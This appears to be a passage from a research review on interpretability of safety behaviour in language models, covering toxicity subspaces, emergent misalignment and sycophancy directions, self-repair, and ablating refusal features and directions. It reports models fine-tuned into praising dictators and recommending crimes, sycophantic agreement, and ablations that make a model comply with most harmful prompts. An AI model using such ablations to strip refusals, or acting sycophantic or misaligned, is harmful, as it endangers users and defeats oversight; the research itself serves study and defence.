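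With two directions per layer, ProFS reduced GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8 out of 100. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 32.5. With only 50 pairs, ProFS still reduced toxicity to 30.6. DPO with 2,000 pairs reduced it only to 36.4, but left perplexity at 29.9. That comparison understates DPO's effect. DPO reduced GPT-2's score by 54% in Lee and colleagues' experiment and 61% in Yang and colleagues', compared with 44% for ProFS. Both groups trained on more pairs, and Lee and colleagues also used a different toxicity classifier.

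The effect of ProFS depended heavily on which layers were edited. Applying it to GPT-2's first ten layers raised the toxicity score to 74.6. Editing all 24 layers left the score at 49.8 and raised perplexity to 46.3. The largest differences between toxic and non-toxic text in the lower layers evidently do not make the model write toxic words.

### A global subspace

Duan and colleagues similarly found that the leading directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-0.6B corresponded to obscenities, but those in the lowest and highest layers often did not. Adding a middle-layer direction to activations in the first or last layer shifted the associated words from neutral to toxic ones. All layers write to the same residual stream, so a direction can keep its meaning from one layer to the next. Duan and colleagues therefore built a single subspace for the whole model.

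The GLOSS method first extracts candidate directions at each layer, as ProFS does. It scores each candidate by the share of its most strongly associated words that appear on a list of bad words, and keeps those that score well above average. It then applies principal component analysis to the remaining directions and keeps enough components to account for a set share of their variation, 75 or 80% depending on the model. GLOSS removes the resulting subspace from the MLP output matrices across a range of layers.

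The subspace had 5 dimensions in GPT-J 6B, 8 in Qwen3-8B-Base and at most 14 in the other four models, which was less than 0.5% of the residual stream's width in every model. In GPT-J, the toxicity score fell from 45.3 to 28.3 and perplexity rose from 13.2 to 14.3. In Qwen3-8B-Base, toxicity fell from 45.2 to 25.3 and perplexity rose from 10.6 to 11.4. On a second set of prompts, chosen to provoke toxicity through longer passages, the Qwen model's score fell further, from 61.4 to 13.4.

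GLOSS reduced toxicity more than ProFS in all six models on the first set of prompts. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the global subspace, but GLOSS also edited more layers in four of the models. Where both methods edited the same layers, toxicity was clearly lower with GLOSS in Llama-3.1-8B (24.5 against 29.6) and about the same in Gemma-2-9B (22.8 against 23.1). The advantage of a global subspace is therefore less certain than the overall results suggest.

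### A gradient-based subspace

Both methods derive their directions from differences between texts, and such differences can correlate with toxicity without causing it. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead measured which changes to the activations would make toxic words more likely. They had each model continue 2,000 prompts and marked a token as toxic if deleting it sharply reduced a classifier's toxicity score for the continuation. For each toxic token, they computed the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the final layer's activation. They then applied singular value decomposition to all the gradients to obtain the subspace.

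This method does not edit weights. It shrinks the component in the subspace while the model runs:

h′ = h − βPh

The strength β was between 0.1 and 0.6, so some of the component always remained. Singh and colleagues used 1,024 directions for every model, following earlier work. In Mistral-7B, toxicity fell from 50.4 to 31.4 and perplexity rose from 7.7 to 9.2. The edit had almost no effect in GPT-2 Medium, which they attributed to the limited capacity of small models.

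A simpler explanation is that the edit shrank every activation in GPT-2 Medium by the same factor. The model's residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, so 1,024 directions at right angles span all of it. P is then the identity matrix, and with β = 0.1 the edit becomes h′ = 0.9h, which removes no direction and can't single out toxicity. Mistral-7B and GPT-J have 4,096 dimensions, so the edit in those models acted on a quarter of the space.

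GPT-J is the only model on which researchers have tested all three methods. The table includes two tests of ProFS because toxicity scores before editing differed between the studies.

| Method | Model | Directions | Toxicity before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProFS | GPT-2 Medium | 2 per layer | 48.0, 26.8 | 29.7, 32.5 |
| ProFS, tested by Duan and colleagues | GPT-J 6B | 10 per layer | 45.3, 37.4 | 13.2, 14.5 |
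| ProFS, tested by Singh and colleagues | GPT-J 6B | 10 per layer | 50.9, 42.3 | 13.4, 16.0 |
| GLOSS | GPT-J 6B | 5 | 45.3, 28.3 | 13.2, 14.3 |
| GLOSS | Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 45.2, 25.3 | 10.6, 11.4 |
| Gradient-based | GPT-J 6B | 1,024 | 50.9, 36.2 | 13.4, 15.3 |
| Gradient-based | Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 50.4, 31.4 | 7.7, 9.2 |
| Gradient-based | GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 54.3, 53.9 | 30.0, 30.2 |

### Is toxicity low-dimensional?

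The number of directions for GPT-J ranges from 5 to 1,024, and the method with the fewest reduced toxicity the most. The three numbers do not estimate the same quantity. GLOSS removes the same five directions from every layer it edits, but the ten ProFS directions can differ between layers, so ProFS may remove far more than ten in total.

Each number depends heavily on a choice the researchers made. Uppaal and colleagues used a statistical estimator capped at ten, because they expected the toxic signal to lie in the top few directions. It mostly returned two or three. They then chose the final number by testing, using two for GPT-2 and ten for every other model. The GLOSS dimension depends on the minimum score for a candidate and the share of variation kept, both of which Duan and colleagues tuned for each model. Keeping more components reduced toxicity further but also raised perplexity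 further, so the reported dimension is a compromise they chose. It would support a claim about toxicity itself only if adding directions beyond it had little further effect, as in Wang and colleagues' definition of steering dimensionality.

Word lists also shape the result. GLOSS selected its directions for their overlap with a list of bad words, so they were largely guaranteed to correspond to obscenities. Duan and colleagues nevertheless take this correspondence as compelling evidence for GLOSS. The method would have discarded a direction for politely expressed contempt, because its score would have been close to zero.

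The gradient-based method has no word list, but it is tied to vocabulary in another way. If the final step of the model multiplies h by one vector w for each token, the gradient for a toxic token y is

w_y − Σ pⱼwⱼ

where pⱼ is the model's probability for token j. This is the token's own output vector minus an average over the vocabulary. The subspace is therefore built largely from the output vectors of the toxic tokens that appeared, and a larger vocabulary of insults would tend to give it more dimensions.

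All three studies measured toxicity with Detoxify, an automatic classifier that responds strongly to particular words. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, an edited Qwen3-14B describes a man pulling a woman towards him and trying to kiss her. The passage scored 0.17, compared with 0.99 for the unedited model's more explicit version, a drop that reflects the change in wording much better than the harm that remains in the scene. An edit can also lower the score by breaking the model. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects the average embedding, GPT-2's toxicity score dropped to 9.9, far lower than with the full method, but its perplexity tripled and it wrote nonsense.

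Uppaal and colleagues tested prompts that had harmful intent but no toxic vocabulary, such as a request for help stealing bank logins, and reported that an edited Mistral-7B recognised the intent. However, they had edited that model using general preference data, so these examples provide little evidence about subspaces built from toxic text.

The choice of subspace still matters. Duan and colleagues removed random subspaces of the same size and found practically no reduction in toxicity. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 46.2 after this removal, slightly above the unedited model's 45.2. Puzzlingly, removing eight random dimensions out of 4,096 raised perplexity from 10.6 to 13.8, more than GLOSS did, whereas removing random subspaces did no harm in the LEACE experiments on LLaMA 7B.

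These results support at most the claim that a few directions carry much of the tendency to write explicit toxic words. Some of that tendency remains after editing. After GLOSS, toxicity scores on the main set of prompts were still 62% of their original value for GPT-J and 56% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Adding the gradient-based edit on top of ProFS lowered GPT-J's score from 42.3 to 34.0, so the ProFS directions had not captured everything the classifier labels as toxic.

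### Directions in the weight update

DPO changes thousands of neurons slightly, while ProFS removes a handful of directions. These descriptions are compatible because a change can be spread over all the neurons and still be low-dimensional in the space they write to. In the worked example, all 4,096 value vectors move along u, so the matrix of their changes has rank one, meaning it contains only one independent direction.

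Uppaal and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. They computed the first gradient step that DPO would take on GPT-2's value vectors and measured how much of it lay in the ProFS subspace. The share was well above that of a random matrix, and it was larger in later layers and with more examples. They also show, under a simplified model, that this gradient is built from the same kind of embedding differences as ProFS, but with more noise.

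The same approach extends to safety training in general. Subtract a model's weights before training from its weights afterwards, and decompose the difference:

ΔW = W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The terms are ordered by size, so the top-ranked ones account for most of the change. Two 2025 studies reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether those top-ranked terms encode safety.

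*LoX* (2025), short for low-rank extrapolation, adds a further multiple of the top-ranked terms to a safety-trained model. If those terms carry safety, the edit should strengthen it. After fine-tuning on harmless or harmful data, edited models had compliance rates 11 to 54 percentage points lower than unedited ones. *LoX* concludes that safety depends on a low-rank part of the weights that fine-tuning easily disturbs.

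*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tests whether any such subspace governs safety selectively. It reports five experiments on five open-weight models, covering weights and activations, and finds none. Directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened other behaviour, and prompts with different implications for safety activated overlapping representations.

*LoX* compares the same model with and without an edit. Its percentages measure how much safety remains, but not how much else the top-ranked directions control. The second study compares the effects of one subspace on several kinds of behaviour. An edit to a subspace can preserve safety even if that subspace also affects other behaviours.

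Suppose that safety increases with movement along a = (0.8, 0.6) and general helpfulness with movement along b = (0.6, 0.8), and that the largest direction of the training update is (1, 0). Moving one unit along it raises safety by 0.8 and helpfulness by 0.6. Extrapolating the update makes the model safer, as in *LoX*, but the direction is plainly not specific to safety. A selective direction does exist in this example. Moving along (0.8, −0.6) leaves helpfulness unchanged, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and raises safety by

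0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28

That is only about a third of the effect of the largest direction, so a search among the top-ranked directions would probably miss it. Failing to find a selective subspace is therefore weaker evidence than finding one would be. Still, five models gave the same result, so it is fairly likely that no large, easily identified selective subspace exists.

The findings themselves do not conflict. An important part of safety training's effect seems to lie in the top-ranked directions, which also serve other functions. *LoX* attributes its gains to the edit moving the weights into a flatter region, where small changes affect compliance less. This explanation does not require the directions to be specific to safety.

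The studies disagree more about how such directions can be used. Extrapolation only requires that the directions matter for safety, and later training can still change them. A defence that prevents fine-tuning from changing them also requires that they be separable from whatever the model has to learn, and the second study gives good reason to doubt that they are.

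## Transfer tests on emergent misalignment and sycophancy

A transfer test checks whether two cases of a behaviour depend on the same direction. Researchers find a direction in one model, dataset or form of the behaviour, ablate it in another, and see whether the behaviour decreases there too.

As with the refusal categories, the result should depend on how similar the two directions are. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, 36% of the signal remains after ablation, which may be too little to trigger the behaviour. At 0.04, 99.8% remains, so the ablation should have almost no effect.

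Ablation can reduce a behaviour by damaging the model, so a successful transfer needs a comparison with ablating random directions. A failed transfer means little unless ablating the direction reduces the behaviour in the model it came from.

### Misalignment directions in fine-tuned models

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. Other researchers later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

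In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned versions of one Qwen2.5 model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts their results. The directions from different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one model's direction at every layer cut its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating the same direction in two models trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment. Soligo and colleagues noted that finding one effective direction does not rule out a representation with more dimensions.

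Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same responses through an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

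Adding the subspace to the unmodified model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same length produced none. Ablating the subspace in a model fine-tuned on harmful data removed only 36% of the misalignment. Soligo and colleagues removed much more, but their direction came from a misaligned model and they ablated it at every layer, whereas Nadaf intervened at three. The unmodified model may therefore contain only part of what fine-tuning uses.

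Similar directions could still come from different computations. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice respectively. They copied each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activations moved along the misalignment direction. Of 368 candidate heads, three ranked in the top five for all three models. Random top-five lists would share fewer than 0.001 heads on average, although some heads may be influential in any fine-tuned version of the model.

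Replacing each model's top five heads with the original model's versions made misaligned answers less common in all three models, with a modest effect in the medical model and a large one in the other two. The rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers gave rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%, respectively.

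Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models. The swapped outputs restored 59 to 119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned responses. This is good evidence for a shared mechanism in these three models, but all three were fine-tuned on bad advice, and the generation and swap tests used only nine prompts.

### Transfer between model families

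Unrelated models have different activation spaces, so transferring a direction between them also requires a mapping. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on insecure code and used linear regression to map directions between them. Syed measured how many of 115 non-coding prompts received answers containing code or references to insecure programming.

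Subtracting a model's own direction reduced this number by 21 to 51. Directions mapped from another model family reduced it by 13 to 46 in six of twelve pairings, but random or perpendicular vectors of the same length did comparably well, so these reductions do not by themselves show successful transfer.

Random vectors that Syed matched in length to a model's own direction had almost no effect in three of the four families. The mapped directions may therefore have been much longer, and a long enough vector may disrupt the fine-tuned behaviour whichever way it points. Without the random controls, the experiment would have seemed to show that the four model families share a misalignment direction.

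### Insecure code and advice

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the direction is shared even among models fine-tuned from the same original model. The datasets that had given similar directions all consisted of requests for advice, so the researchers added insecure code and rewrote other datasets as programming tasks. For example, a question about music became a request to write a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music. The table gives the cosine similarities between the resulting misalignment directions.

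| Model | Training data compared | Average | Range across layers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
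| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The Qwen results show how much the format matters. The medical model's direction was closer to that of a model trained to like out-of-tune recorder solos than to that of a model trained on the same medical advice written as code. Changing the format also reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%, so some of the lower similarity could be noise if the reformatted models gave fewer misaligned responses from which to compute a direction.

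Li and colleagues then ran a transfer test on the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%.

The increase is strange, because ablating a direction with a cosine similarity of −0.04 should have had almost no effect. One possible explanation is that zero is an arbitrary value for the component. If the medical model's activations have a component of −3 along the insecure-code direction d, ablation gives

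h′ = h − d(−3) = h + 3d

This is the same as steering by 3 along d, the direction that represents misalignment in the other model. If adding d also causes misalignment in the medical model, ablation would increase misalignment, and the two models would share more than the cosine suggests. Alternatively, the edit may have disturbed something that keeps the medical model's answers safe. The comparison lacks a random control and a test of the insecure-code direction in its own model, which would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment is a clear exception to the claim that misalignment has a universal direction, though it involves only one pair of models.

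### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads from the training data to prompts that the original model represents similarly. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully and ran them through each model before fine-tuning. For a prompt with activation x, the distance is

1 − cos(x, μ)

where μ is the average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, an AI judge scored how harmful the model's answer to each prompt was.

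Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so closer prompts received more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, it averaged −0.07. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hide much of the variation between individual prompts. For the three advice datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer harmfully. This was not true for insecure code, so open-endedness cannot explain the whole pattern.

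*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) supports a similar account. Misalignment spread more readily between domains that shared a task, such as tutoring, than between different tasks in similar domains. Medical, financial and sports advice share a task, which may be why their directions are similar.

Distance predicted harmfulness poorly when Li and colleagues made small changes to prompts by paraphrasing questions or appending random tokens, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction they fitted for each model to predict harmfulness had higher correlations, from 0.33 to 0.75. So position relative to the training data helps predict harmfulness, but reducing it to a single distance discards too much information.

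They also argue that emergent misalignment differs from adopting an evil persona, because the distance pattern mostly disappeared when they told the original models to be evil. The correlation then averaged −0.08 across four models, but ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. In Olmo, the evil prompt gave nearly the same correlation as fine-tuning (−0.66 and −0.65), so the distinction did not hold in every model.

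The distance account is compatible with a shared direction. Fine-tuning could move every activation along the same direction d, but move it less the further it is from the training data. Distance would then predict how strongly a prompt triggers the behaviour, and d would describe what changes inside the model. The low cosine similarities are therefore better evidence against a universal direction than the correlation with distance.

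### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Sycophancy is flattering a user or agreeing with them excessively. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguished agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise. The tests used arithmetic and simple facts that the models demonstrably knew, so ignorance could not explain agreement with a false claim.

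In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately in the last layers. The praise direction's cosine similarity with each of the other two stayed below 0.2 in all layers. The same pattern appeared in several other models.

A model does not need a dedicated sycophancy feature to produce this pattern. Suppose it stores only whether it agrees (1 or −1) and whether the claim is true (1 or −1), with all four combinations equally common. Sycophantic agreement is (1, −1), and the other three combinations average to (−1/3, 1/3), so the difference in means is (4/3, −4/3). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives (4/3, 4/3), so the two directions are orthogonal. In early layers that do not yet represent whether the claim is true, the second coordinate would be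 zero and the two directions would coincide.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed a subspace for each behaviour, built from its directions in nine datasets. In later layers, the behaviour's original direction could then no longer detect it (AUROC 0.44 to 0.55), but the other two behaviours remained detectable. The loss of detection is almost guaranteed, because the ablation removes the direction used for detection. Only a refitted classifier could show whether any information about the behaviour remained. It is more informative that the other two behaviours remained detectable. Steering also stayed selective after they removed the subspaces of the other behaviours.

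The steering tests of agreement have a subtler problem. Adding the sycophantic direction to Qwen3-30B changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and the other behaviours by at most 1.0. However, the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim in the test and almost no false ones. Adding a single, general agreement direction would therefore also have raised only sycophantic agreement, and subtracting it would have lowered only genuine agreement. Subtracting the genuine direction had that same effect.

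A test with harder questions avoids part of this problem. Before steering, 49.8% of the model's answers agreed with misinformation, so steering could either raise or lower sycophantic agreement. Steering along the genuine-agreement direction still changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other behaviour. The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger, because their directions differ at every depth and neither agreement direction affected praise.

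Even agreement with false claims and agreement with opinions may be encoded differently, depending on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied models that gave in when a user pushed back. In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for the two forms had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each steered the other form about as well as its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11. The factual direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points, and the opinion direction changed it by 11. Opinion sycophancy changed by 59 points with the opinion direction and by 19 with the factual direction.

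Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted Gemma-2-9B to produce three forms of sycophancy: warm agreement, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. The forms were easy to distinguish in the activations but shared a dominant direction. This would explain why a single steering vector can change sycophancy in general.

Adding eight directions for a mode reproduced 98% of the shift for approval-seeking and 86% for warmth, but only 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing a mode's directions had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the layer's whole activation. Jain and colleagues attribute this small effect to redundancy. However, they removed the directions at only one layer and the last token, so the same information could still reach later layers from earlier tokens.

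### Steering agreement with opinions and facts

An intervention against sycophancy should not stop a model from agreeing with true claims, such as that the Earth is round. Buchan (2026) tested this in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* by giving Llama-3-8B both sides of each topic. A model that agrees with both "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats" is probably deferring to the user.

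Steering with the difference in means between disagreement and agreement reduced agreement on these sycophantic items by 88.9%, from an average of 93.2%. It also reduced agreement with correct facts, where the model should agree, but only by 14.3%, from an average of 95.7%.

The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement lay in largely different subspaces, but the steering direction projected almost equally onto both (a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97). Its overlap with the two subspaces therefore doesn't explain why steering affected the two kinds of agreement differently. Buchan suggests that the difference arises later, as the model generates its answer, or in individual attention heads whose signals mix in the residual stream.

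A difference in how firmly the model agrees could also produce this result. Let s be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", so that the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This probability is 99.3% when s is 5 and 99.999% when s is 12, and 20 trials per item are too few to tell these apart. If steering lowers s by 7 in both cases, the probabilities become 12% and 99.3%. The direction would then have the same effect on s for both kinds of agreement, even though the answers change much more for one than for the other.

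The effect of the prompt fits this explanation. The main experiment asked the model to answer as a friend in casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, sycophantic agreement was only 5% before any steering. Weaker steering reduced agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70% with the neutral prompt, but by only 3% with the casual one. The casual prompt may raise the score for "yes" on every statement, so that steering has to lower it further before the model stops agreeing with correct facts. Measuring the scores before steering would test this directly.

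### The failed capitulation direction

A transfer test can also fail because no usable direction is found to begin with. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then challenged their answers. When the first answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. They looked for a direction in the models' activations, just before the second answer, that would predict the switch.

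In a pilot with 52 conversations, a difference in means seemed to work, with an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to compute it. On questions left out of the computation, the AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. With more data, the best scores on left-out questions were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama. Both were below 0.70, the minimum set in advance for a usable direction, so no ablation was run. The same method had an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting whether a challenge was present.

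That control shows that the method finds large differences, but the method could still miss smaller ones. Suppose that a true direction predicts switching with an AUROC of 0.9, and that activations otherwise vary equally in all of Qwen's 1,536 dimensions. The difference in means, estimated from 48 pairs of conversations (roughly the number available for Qwen), would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.22 with the true direction and an expected AUROC of about 0.61 on new questions. These figures are only illustrative, because real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, but a fairly strong direction could fail this test for lack of data.

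Aamir and Bin Adil accept that they might have got a different result with larger models, attention heads, nonlinear classifiers or subspaces. Their pilot is still a good reason to distrust directions that researchers have tested only on the data used to find them.

### What a failed transfer shows

A failed transfer shows that ablating one particular direction does not control the behaviour in another setting, but the two settings may still share something important. Suppose the misalignment directions of two models are (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the first coordinate is harmful intent and the second is a difference in style that has opposite signs in the two models. The cosine similarity is zero, so ablating (1, −1) leaves an activation of (1, 1) unchanged. But ablating (1, 0) would remove harmful intent from both models, because both represent it along that axis.

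The difference in means cannot separate the shared coordinate from the style. To do that, researchers would need to use prompts that vary harm while holding style constant, or extract what directions from many datasets have in common. The low similarity between advice and insecure code shows that a direction computed in the usual way from one dataset is an unreliable remedy for misalignment from another, but it does not rule out a shared coordinate.

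The term "emergent misalignment" comes closest to naming a single internal object in models fine-tuned from the same original on similar kinds of bad advice, because both directions and attention heads transfer between them. "Sycophancy" covers at least two objects, since praise and agreement are separable in every model that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested. Agreement seems to divide further in some models but not in others. The name of a behaviour alone therefore doesn't reliably indicate what an ablation will remove, and each form of the behaviour needs its own test.

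## Recovery tests while the ablation stays in place

Ablating part of a model changes what every later layer receives. Those layers may then partly restore the behaviour within the same run, so a behaviour that survives an ablation may still depend heavily on the ablated part. It may also be possible to recover a behaviour that disappears by some other route while the ablation is active.

### Self-repair

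Self-repair occurs when other parts of a model compensate, in the same run, for a part that a researcher has ablated. To measure it, researchers compare a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the score of the token the model predicts. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the component and let all later layers respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because the ablation should also disrupt later components that rely on the missing output.

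McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named player plays. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the predicted token. Some late MLPs that normally lower that token's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

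Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in the token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction.

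Normalization causes some of this recovery. Before computing the scores, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the scores. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect.

The effect of a single ablation can therefore be much smaller than the component's actual contribution. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence about John giving a drink to Mary, where the last word should be "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name. Ablating all three reduced the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensated.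 Ablating those eight heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations added together.

Gong and colleagues prove that an idle backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in every measurement of the intact model. They therefore ablate the main heads first, then look for components whose ablation now does more damage than before. This method identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they started from other sets of three heads whose ablation did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, which shows that the backups are specific to the heads they replace.

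These experiments ablated heads and layers, whereas refusal research mostly ablates a direction at every layer. Under that kind of ablation, a later head could compensate only by writing along another direction.

### Every ablation as a dose

A simpler explanation for "repair" than a reaction to damage would be that later components always counteract earlier ones, and do so less when there is less to counteract. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first lowers the score by only 0.3, even though no new component has become active.

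Opposition of this kind is common in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The strength of the reversal depended on how much the previous layer had added.

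Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, turn this into a general account of self-repair. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. Let a be a component's value on one statement, a′ its value on the other, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing a with any value v then amounts to a dose

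λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the component alone, 0 removes whatever distinguishes the two statements, and −1 swaps in the value from the opposite statement. They found that the contribution of a later component to the verdict roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, if b = 0.5 and γ = −0.8, the component contributes −0.3 in the unedited model and 0.5 at a dose of 0. It follows the same rule at both doses, but a researcher who saw only those two values might conclude that the ablation had recruited a backup. The rule also allows for idle backups like those Gong and colleagues describe. With b = 0.8 and γ = −0.8, the contribution is zero in the unedited model and 0.8 at a dose of 0.

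Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect). The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because they chose components that write words to do with truth and falsity. They also tested only one task, with one-word answers.

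The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and a common ablation can easily fall outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues did not study refusal, but their formula is easy to apply to it. Suppose that activations have a component of 5 along the refusal direction on a harmful prompt and 1 on a matched harmless one. Setting the component to zero is a dose of

2(0 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −1.5

which goes further than swapping in the harmless value. If the components were 2 and 1, the same ablation would be a dose of −3. One ablation therefore gives each prompt a different dose, and two studies could see different amounts of compensation for this reason alone.

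The account is persuasive for the task studied, but a single ablation still understates the role of the ablated part, whether a backup component becomes active or an opposing component weakens.

### Dormant refusal features

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of compensation in refusal. They used sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to find sets of features whose ablation made the models answer harmful prompts. Across 861 prompts, these sets contained 2,538 different features for Gemma and 110 for Llama.

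Many of them, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts where they were supposed to matter. Setting an inactive feature to zero should have no effect, but when Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the ablation, the number of prompts answered fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. The inactive features had evidently become active once the ablation suppressed the others.

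It is less clear whether these dormant features form a backup system for refusal, especially in Llama. About 74% of Llama's dormant features became active on the fixed tokens of the chat template, nearly all of them on the first token. Because a token in these models receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, the first token's activation is the same whatever request follows, apart from the effects of the edit. A feature that becomes active there therefore can't be detecting a harmful request. It could still affect refusal, because every later token can receive information from the first, but it looks more like a response to the edit than a second detector of harm.

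The evidence from Gemma is better than the evidence from Llama. Gemma's dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens. When Prakash and colleagues raised these features' activations on the first token, the model called meditation "potentially harmful", and when they raised them further, it refused to answer questions about meditation. In Llama, the same test produced only garbled text containing the word "no".

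When equal numbers of random active features were ablated, Llama answered no prompts and Gemma answered five, so general damage does not explain the main result. But the exact counts depend on the autoencoder. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points share only about 30% of their features.

### Ablating layer by layer

Refusal also seems redundant across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective single direction comes from layer 12, and ablating it at all 32 layers made the model comply with 97% of 100 harmful prompts. Ablating each layer's own difference in means also gave 97% compliance, and doing so at every layer except 12 gave 98%.

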